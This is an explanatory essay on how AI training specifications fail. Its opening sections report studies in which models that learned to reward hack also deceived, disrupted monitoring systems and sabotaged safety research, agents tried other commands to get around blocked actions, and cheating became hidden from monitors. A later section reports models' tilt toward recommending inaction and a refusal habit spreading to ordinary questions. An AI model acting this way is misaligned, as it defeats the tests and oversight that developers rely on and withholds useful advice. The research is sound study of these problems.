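If training rewards a model for breaking its instructions, the model may also learn to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic investigated this in a November 2025 study of the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its own models. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting the systems that monitor the model, and sabotaging safety research. Training on human feedback afterward removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

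Anthropic had more success with a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed. A model that then exploits the test is following its instructions, so training does not reward it for disobedience. Developers can still see which tests a model can exploit.

The result suggests that the harm came partly from a contradiction between the instructions and the reward. A developer who forbids cheating and then rewards it may teach the model that its prohibitions do not matter. This is an interpretation, since Rogero reports that researchers do not yet understand well why the method works. The method also has gaps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, warns that common remedies can hide the misconduct, so it appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic recommends inoculation prompting as one safeguard among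 several.

### Would the author accept the repair?

A developer can test whether a specification is at fault by repairing it to see whether the failure disappears, then asking its author whether the repaired version is what they meant. Both answers are probably yes for the narrow coding tests. If the tests accepted any function name, correct fixes would pass, and few programmers would say they had meant to require a particular name.

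To correct a model's cheating, developers have to fix the test that taught it to cheat. Fixing one of METR's tasks would stop a model from earning points by cheating on that task, but the model would keep the habit and might cheat elsewhere. When the Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, for example, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero finds general agreement that tests with fewer loopholes reduce cheating but seldom eliminate it.

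Cheating can also seem to disappear because the model has become better at hiding it. METR warns that this may happen if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR suggests that developers instead use the monitor to find the loophole and then close it in the scoring program.

The author's answer also needs care, because anyone who has just seen an embarrassing exploit has a reason to say they never meant to allow it. As a precaution in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed their own view of each task from the description, the tests and the original solution before they saw the automatic analysis. An author could likewise choose between the old and new versions of a test before learning what the model did.

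Inoculation prompting permits a hack in the training instructions, so the instructions no longer conflict with the reward. This reduces the wider misconduct, but the test still rewards hacking even though developers don't want the model to hack.

Some test writers would have good reasons to refuse to change a test. Someone who writes a quiz may want to know how often a model's best guess is right, and the usual grading is correct for that purpose. If a developer used the quiz to decide how a model should talk to the public, the mistake would be the developer's.

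Contradictory rules are the hardest to classify, because fixing them means ranking one above the other. If the people who wrote them would all have chosen the same ranking, they forgot to write it down. If they would have disagreed, they never had a shared intention, and ranking the rules now means making a new choice between values.

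## What does a biased model show about the people who labeled its data?

A model that treats some people unfairly may have learned to do so from the people who labeled its data. Researchers have confirmed this in some cases. In others, the bias came at least partly from another source, or the labels reflected ignorance more than prejudice.

### Dialect in hate-speech labels

The best-documented case concerns programs that detect hate speech. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had sorted into categories such as offensive, abusive, hateful or none of these. The researchers used each tweet's wording to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. The more likely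 a tweet was to be in AAE, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labeled it offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the second (0.35).

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had marked inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The second was also more lenient toward white-aligned English, passing 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that raters had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

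The correlations alone do not prove that the raters were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may not have been typical. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

They therefore tested the raters directly. New raters judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgments per tweet in each. Some raters saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect and instructed to treat that as a clue to the author's race, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

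| What raters were told | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet's dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

With the extra information, people gave between a fifth and a third fewer "yes" answers to the second question. For the first question, only the prompt about race had a statistically significant effect. Some of the original labelers therefore seem not to have known that a phrase that sounds hostile to an outsider can be ordinary in AAE. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

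Sap and colleagues point out that the raters may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't separate that motive from better understanding. It also didn't compare the new labels with the judgments of AAE speakers, so it doesn't show how many of the changes were corrections.

The problem extended beyond two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of labeled tweets. All five classifiers tended to flag AAE as abusive substantially more often than standard English.

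If prejudice produced these labels, raters' attitudes should predict them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities. Raters who scored higher on this scale saw less racism in posts hostile to Black people, with a correlation of −0.57.

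The link was much weaker for AAE posts. Raters with higher scores rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers found no significant link between any attitude and how offensive raters found the AAE posts, and no significant difference between white and Black raters. But in a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, some of them vulgar, conservative raters rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist.

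Measured prejudice therefore explains little about how raters labeled AAE. Hiring more Black raters might not have fixed the labels, since a Black rater may not speak the dialect. The researchers suggest recruiting AAE speakers or people who know that its distinctive words are not inherently toxic.

### Dialect in newer models

Reward models also seem to judge AAE less accurately. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 pairs of answers, in the original English and again after a program converted the prompts and answers to AAE. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a reward model favored a refusal when a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favored revealing the PIN when the same exchange was in AAE.

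All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard English versions than to the converted ones. Clumsy conversion may partly explain this, because AAE speakers rated part of the conversion method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used human-written pairs, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. The models scored those texts without a prompt, which is not how developers normally use them, so neither test settles whether reward models penalize the dialect itself.

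*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models tested favored standard English when continuing AAE text. This preference may come from the pretraining data rather than from raters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier research in which the filters used to clean pretraining data removed AAE disproportionately. The dialect made up at most 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Some of these filters detect toxicity, so earlier labeling errors may have affected which text was used to train newer models.

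Haq and Saldías also discuss research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race but made negative associations when only the dialect suggested it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research showing that additional preference training reduces explicit bias but not implicit bias. This is likely because raters can recognize and reject an openly racist answer, but they seldom see the same request in two dialects and so have little chance to notice that the answers differ.

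### A preference for inaction

A model can also have a bias that people do not share. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' moral advice with people's. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to an earlier version of the paper. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Omission bias is psychologists' term for preferring harm through inaction to harm through action.

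The second study, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant acting or not acting. People did not have this tendency. Suppose a nurse has noticed a colleague's mistake. "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?" concern the same choice, but "no" means keeping quiet in the first case and reporting in the second. If a model answers "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 60% of the time, it recommends keeping quiet 90% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. The average, 65%, measures its preference for inaction, and the 50-point gap measures the effect of the wording.

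The models showed both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and 491 participants. The participants showed neither bias, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The word "amplify" in the paper's title therefore describes the preference for inaction in the earlier dilemmas better than it describes the other results.

To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, one was Meta's chatbot version, and the third, Centaur, was trained further on the results of psychology experiments. PsyPost reports that only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Centaur's result suggests that further training does not automatically create these biases, even when the training data consist of human decisions.

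This is good evidence that something in chatbot training produced the biases in Llama 3.1, but that training combines sample answers, safety training and preference data, and the evidence doesn't show which was responsible. The researchers go further, arguing in a passage quoted by 404 Media that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". But the raters may never have preferred "no" as moral advice. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a habit of refusing could spread to questions that begin "Should I". The researchers would need to vary each type of training separately to find out.

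The format of a question can also distort such tests. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgments could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Cheung, Maier and Lieder guarded against one such effect by reversing their questions. Even so, a model's answer to a short dilemma may be a poor guide to its advice in a long conversation.

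### Political and cultural lean

Measurements of political lean depend on the test too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues scored left- and right-leaning statements with three open reward models, and all three favored the left-leaning ones. When the researchers trained reward models to favor true statements over false ones, those models also gave left-leaning statements higher average scores in 11 of 12 cases. A reward model can therefore lean left even if nobody deliberately trained it on political preferences, but this does not establish whether the lean came from the truth labels or the underlying language model.

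*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used a different test and found a different pattern. It compared how seven reward models scored possible answers to 493 survey questions with how 60 groups of Americans answered them. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education, who are not typically left-leaning. Both studies included UltraRM and at least one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the difference in results is probably due largely to the tests.

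An average can also hide strong views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 language models with American voters, legislators and judges. It found that a model could look moderate overall because its partisan answers canceled out, with some to the left of strong Democrats and others to the right of strong Republicans.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's political views come from pretraining or post-training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the six datasets they sampled. Across eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the average correlation between the balance of opinion in each dataset and the corresponding model's answers was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the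 correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. Political documents were rarer in the post-training data, but leaned further left.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets correlate so closely with one another (0.96) that a model's answers would probably match even a dataset it wasn't trained on. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) analyzed 32 US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views and its post-training data, but that data contained relevant documents for at most 15 of the cases.

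The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical preference data provide stronger evidence of a pretraining effect. Llama and Gemma differed in how highly they ranked words about achievement and relationships, and this difference was already present in the pretrained models' word probabilities. Christian and colleagues also found differences on moral themes such as authority, fairness and loyalty, but these are not the same as a difference between the political left and right.

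Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. They asked pretrained and chatbot versions of models from seven companies which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an imagined conflict, swapping the countries' roles so that the story would favor neither. Six of the seven pretrained models were fairly close to neutral. The largest change between the two versions was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose odds of favoring China rose from slightly below even to about 18 to 1.

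In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's home country or region. Models from Western companies became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable, though only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. A split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance one time in eight.

The two conclusions may be compatible, since pretraining could give a model political tendencies that become visible only once post-training teaches it to answer questions consistently. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that pretrained models scored near zero on political bias and that their chatbot versions leaned left. But Rozado warns in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that pretrained models often ignore instructions or write incoherent text, which could make an existing lean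 look smaller. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen, whose pretrained version almost always chose one of the two permitted answers. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a multiple-choice test could still miss hidden preferences.

Despite their title, Bladon and Bent did not examine the post-training data or the people who produced it. A company's written rules, legal obligations or choice of sample answers could also have caused the shift. Even if the labels caused it, they may not reflect the raters' own opinions. Rozado suggests that raters may choose the answer they think their employer wants.

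### When two demands for fairness conflict

Some complaints about bias would remain even if every label were correct. Consider a score that courts use to predict which defendants will commit another crime. People might reasonably demand that a high-risk flag be equally reliable for every group, and also that the score make mistakes equally often for every group. A formula connects the two demands:

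FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The base rate (p) is the share of a group that will reoffend. Precision (PPV) is the share of flagged people who will reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of future reoffenders whom the score flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it flags.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

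Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend, and that precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

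Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged as high-risk. The court could equalize the false positive rates at 20% by wrongly flagging 160 people in group B instead of 40, but then half the flags in that group would be wrong. It could instead equalize them at 5% by flagging far fewer people in group A, but if precision stayed at 80%, it would flag only 20% of that group's future reoffenders.

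If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that makes some wrong flags and some correct ones cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across the groups. Someone can sincerely want both and notice the conflict only after writing them as formulas. Better raters would not remove the conflict, because the calculation already assumes that everyone knows who will reoffend. The court has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

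Correcting labels can still matter, because a difference in base rates may itself be an error. For instance, police records might overstate reoffending in one group. If AAE tweets are no more toxic than others, as Sap and colleagues assumed, then accurate labels would give both dialects the same base rate, and a hate-speech detector could satisfy both demands. This is a reason to check the labels before concluding that a choice between values is unavoidable.

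### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

People may recognize a bias more easily when a model has learned it from them. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that algorithms trained on behavior fail to reflect people's preferences when psychological biases influence that behavior. If so, people should sometimes object to what an algorithm has learned from their own choices.

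In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) asked participants for ratings that could reflect characteristics such as race, gender or age. Participants saw more bias in the decisions of algorithms trained on their ratings than in the ratings themselves. An algorithm might exaggerate a person's bias, so the researchers also showed some participants their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had produced them. Participants still saw more bias when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, although the ratings were identical.

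Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, an account of the research, reports that the effect persisted when participants could earn a bonus for matching another participant's judgment of the same decisions. It also appeared among women and Black participants. People saw about as much bias in algorithms trained on their decisions as in other people's decisions, which suggests they were lenient toward themselves rather than especially harsh toward algorithms. They were more likely to see the influence of race in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, but they were not more likely to see the influence of defensible considerations such as user reviews.

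Participants were also more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them. A developer could show raters the patterns in their own labels, presented as a model's output, and ask whether they approve. Morewedge proposes something similar to train people to recognize their biases, but told Advanced Science News that the work is at an early stage.

The experiments do not show that people would make less biased decisions afterward. Participants earned the bonus for agreeing with another participant, not for accuracy, so those who saw more bias did not necessarily see it correctly. Most people also already accept that race should not affect a rating. They agree less about whether a chatbot should encourage someone with a risky plan, so a rater who noticed a pattern of favoring encouragement might defend it.

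A chatbot also reflects any one person's judgments much less closely than the algorithms in these experiments do. Its behavior combines the labels of many people with the effects of pretraining and the developer's rules. Someone who took a chatbot's habit of answering "no" as a reflection of their own bias would probably be mistaken.

People who study a biased model to learn about their own biases may also pick up some of the model's bias without noticing. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that working with a biased algorithm increased people's bias about as much as working with an accurate one improved their accuracy. Yet participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

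## Can ratings alone show whether a judgment is a mistake or a value?

In the cases so far, researchers identified mistakes with evidence from outside the ratings. They told raters which dialect a tweet was in, checked facts themselves or compared answers with known solutions. Such checks are slow and expensive, but no algorithm can replace them by studying ratings alone, even millions of them. Working out both what raters want and where they go wrong requires assumptions that the ratings do not provide.

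### Why predicting ratings is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. He argued that even with these, finding any reasonable approximation of what the person wants was still a wide-open problem.

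For a rater, the table would list every rating the person would ever give. A reward model that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce every mistake in it. More accurate predictions therefore only lead to better imitation of the raters. To do better than the raters, a developer needs a model of their errors that specifies which parts of their choices to discard. Christiano called the error model "the main affair."

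Ordinary RLHF already contains a simple error model. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a rater usually picks the better answer but sometimes errs at random, mostly when the two answers are close in quality. This assumption, known as noisy rationality, does not account for systematic error, so if praise sways most raters, the formula treats praise as something they value.

Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. It probably isn't good enough for designing a city or running a company.

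### Many values fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behavior, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the person if

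p(R) = π

where π is the person's complete behavior. The theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π whatever the values are.

Take the rater who picked answer A, which praises the bakery plan, over answer B, which warns about payroll taxes. At least four explanations fit:

| What the rater values | How the rater decides | Choice |
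|---|---|---|
| Comfort for the user | Picks the more comforting answer | A |
| Truth | Lets the warmth of A color the judgment | A |
| Truth | Does not know that employers owe payroll taxes | A |
| Discouraging the user | Always picks the opposite of what they want | A |

The last explanation is absurd, but nothing in the choice rules it out.

If more ratings show that a rater picks the answer that warns of a cost whenever the cost is well known, but the comforting answer that omits it when the cost is obscure, ignorance looks likelier than a preference for comfort. But those ratings also fit someone who values honesty about well-known costs and comfort about obscure ones. Most people would dismiss that explanation because the values are so strange, but they would be relying on their own sense of what people want, not on the ratings.

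The same ambiguity appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let v be A's lead over B in what raters value, and let e be the extra push that error gives to A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + e)))

The ratings reveal only the sum of v and e. If 70% of raters pick A, the sum is 0.85. It could be that v is 0.85 and nobody made an error, or that v is −1 and e is 1.85, in which case only 27% would pick A if nothing swayed them. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so collecting more ratings won't show the developer which is right.

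An AI system that acts on the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, the person might have values under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss. They see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without further assumptions.

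### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would pick out a sensible explanation of a person's behavior. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

- The person values nothing, and the planner is just a list of what the person does.
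- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the most valued action.
- The person dislikes doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the least valued action.

Each of these three explanations needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behavior. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that description, because applying its planner to its values reproduces the behavior. So all three are among the simplest available.

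For ratings, the second explanation is that every rating shows exactly what the rater values and nobody ever makes a mistake. This explanation is simple and fits the data perfectly, but it would fit any ratings equally well, so the fit is no evidence that it is true.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't even show whether they want something or its opposite. If you reverse all the values and have the planner pick the worst option instead of the best, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

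The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which basic steps such as reversing a sign are short. They also considered other measures of simplicity, but counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but probably not other absurd ones.

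They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to describe people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the sensible explanation were just as simple, its simplicity would be no reason to choose it over the absurd ones.

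### When the model of error is wrong

A developer therefore has to assume something about how raters err, and the assumption may be wrong. Most research on the consequences of a wrong assumption concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions rather than from ratings.

In *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they wanted a walk.

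They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One algorithm modeled her as rational apart from random noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she did the work, its estimate of how much she cared returned only to about where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to noise. A second algorithm allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that she did not care.

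A wrong explanation can predict behavior well. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts what they do on 99 of the 100 days. For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy at predicting new ratings is weak evidence that it has captured what raters value.

Using the wrong model of human error can make people's goals harder to infer than the errors themselves do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their goals. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt the results far more than the differences between biases did. For example, a short-sighted agent may settle for a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one farther away. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality would infer that the nearby reward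 is nearly as good. With the right model, some biases made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality would have.

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model stay small in the inferred goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are fairly optimistic. They prove that a tiny error can be disastrous, but only by constructing a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They then prove a limit for better-behaved cases:

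average squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts. The constant c roughly measures how sharply behavior depends on goals. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The result requires a condition that usually sounds natural. For example, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who prefers it to switch to vanilla. The researchers admit that some simple problems violate this condition.

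Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The more accurately the researchers modeled the players, the better they could estimate where the players were trying to land. But the researchers had set the landing site, so they already knew the crashes were mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single set of goals fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on these rankings, Skalse and Abate prove that standard methods are not guaranteed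 to infer roughly correct goals if the model of the person is even slightly wrong, for example about how much the person discounts future rewards.

These conclusions are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what can be guaranteed for every possible set of goals, while Hong and colleagues study average errors under favorable conditions. The result about discounting also has little relevance to a rater who only compares two answers.

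An earlier theorem, from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), is more relevant to ratings. It shows that an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality can identify the best actions even if it assumes the wrong amount of noise, as long as people choose those actions more often than any others. By analogy, a reward model can be accurate despite many careless raters, but not when most raters share a mistake.

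### Learning the errors from data

An algorithm could try to learn how people err instead of assuming it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences together with false beliefs and inconsistency over time. The second algorithm in the Alice example used the same approach. This approach requires researchers to list the possible biases in advance and describe mathematically how each affects choices. The algorithm will treat any bias missing from the list as a preference or as noise.

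A developer could list flattery as a bias and estimate how strongly it sways raters. Movva and colleagues already use regressions to estimate how features like this affect votes. But the estimate would be the same whether flattery misled the raters or was something they wanted. The developer already decided that it misled them when listing it as a bias.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases without such a list by observing behavior on many similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann identify two assumptions in an early version of this work. One is that people are close to noisily rational. The other is that researchers have training examples in which they already know the person's goal, so they can learn how the person falls short of it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification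 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues still found significant practical challenges.

A developer could apply the second idea to ratings by starting with factual questions. If raters often chose flattering falsehoods on those questions, the developer could estimate how much flattery raised the ratings and subtract that effect from ratings of personal advice. This assumes that raters wanted the truth on the factual questions, which is reasonable. It also assumes that favoring warmth is as much of a mistake when rating advice as when rating factual answers, and someone who wants accuracy from an encyclopedia and encouragement from a friend would disagree.

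### When raters differ from one another

Pooling ratings from many people creates another problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, what mood they were in or which instructions they followed.

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from response X over response Y, while the other 40% lose 5. If everyone votes for what is better for them, X wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher. But the average effect of giving X instead of Y is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. If the minority lost only 0.1, the average effect would be +0.56, but the votes would be identical because they don't record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only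 comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, since each user may have correctly judged what was useful to them.

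When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two answers.

The Borda count can put the majority's favorite in second place. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Y, Z, X, and 10% rank them Z, Y, X. The table shows how often each answer wins.

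| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| Z | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Although 60% of raters like answer X best, Y gets the highest score because it almost always beats Z. If the developer had left out Z, X would have won. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer included.

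Hidden context is harmless when it only adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context, using a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% with the harmlessness data, and only 53% with both, a sign that the ratings followed conflicting standards.

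The method can reveal a conflict but not its cause, because it represents a rater's irrationality, a difference in values and a difference in instructions in the same way, as a hidden variable that changes the rating.

Asking raters how strongly they feel would supply some of the missing information. But the developer would have to decide how one person's loss compares with another's gain, and the figure of −1.4 already depends on such a decision. More fundamentally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a single scale of benefit neglects the possibility that some values cannot be compared at all. Raters might also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that even with simple comparisons, raters may be able to influence the model by misreporting their preferences.

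### What reasons and second thoughts add

People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so it must be possible, at least sometimes, to tell a mistake from a value. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

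A natural reply to their theorem is that developers have more evidence than a list of choices. Raters can give reasons, psychologists know a lot about how people err, and a developer can ask again after supplying a missing fact. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that mistakes can never be identified. It does not refute the theorem, because giving a reason or a second answer is also behavior, and a complete record would include it. Each kind of evidence helps only if the developer makes a further assumption:

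- Reasons help if they reflect what the rater cares about. A rater who was swayed by warmth may sincerely explain that answer A was more useful.
- Psychology can show that warmth, or the order of the answers, changes ratings. To call the effect an error, the developer must assume that it is not part of what the rater values. Almost everyone would agree about the order of the answers, but not about warmth.
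- Asking again helps if the second judgment deserves more weight than the first. This is plausible when the rater has only learned a relevant fact, but less so when someone has been arguing with them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments for one side. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values.

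Knowing how someone reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and calls a bet. She may want the money and believe her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. If an observer could see that she had worked out the odds from the cards and ignored his manner, the first explanation would be much more likely. But to see this in her brain, the observer would have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented the opponent.

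Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Few people would defend a rating that depended on which answer came first, or one that the rater withdrew after learning about payroll taxes. But suppose the rater knows about the taxes, still picks A, and says that encouragement matters more. To call that choice a mistake, the developer would have to claim to understand the rater's values better than the rater does.

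## What tests separate a mistake from a value in practice?

A developer needs evidence beyond the ratings to tell whether the rater who praised the bakery plan made a mistake. The developer could show the rater the same two answers a week later, swap the order of the answers, explain payroll taxes, or ask what made answer A better. Each test catches only some mistakes.

### Whose standard counts

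The tests compare a judgment with standards the rater already holds or would accept after thinking it over. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this kind of justification in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People amend a rule of reasoning if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls applied the method to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. He excluded some judgments from the start, including those people make hesitantly, while upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A user's rating of praise for their own business plan would be suspect for the last reason.

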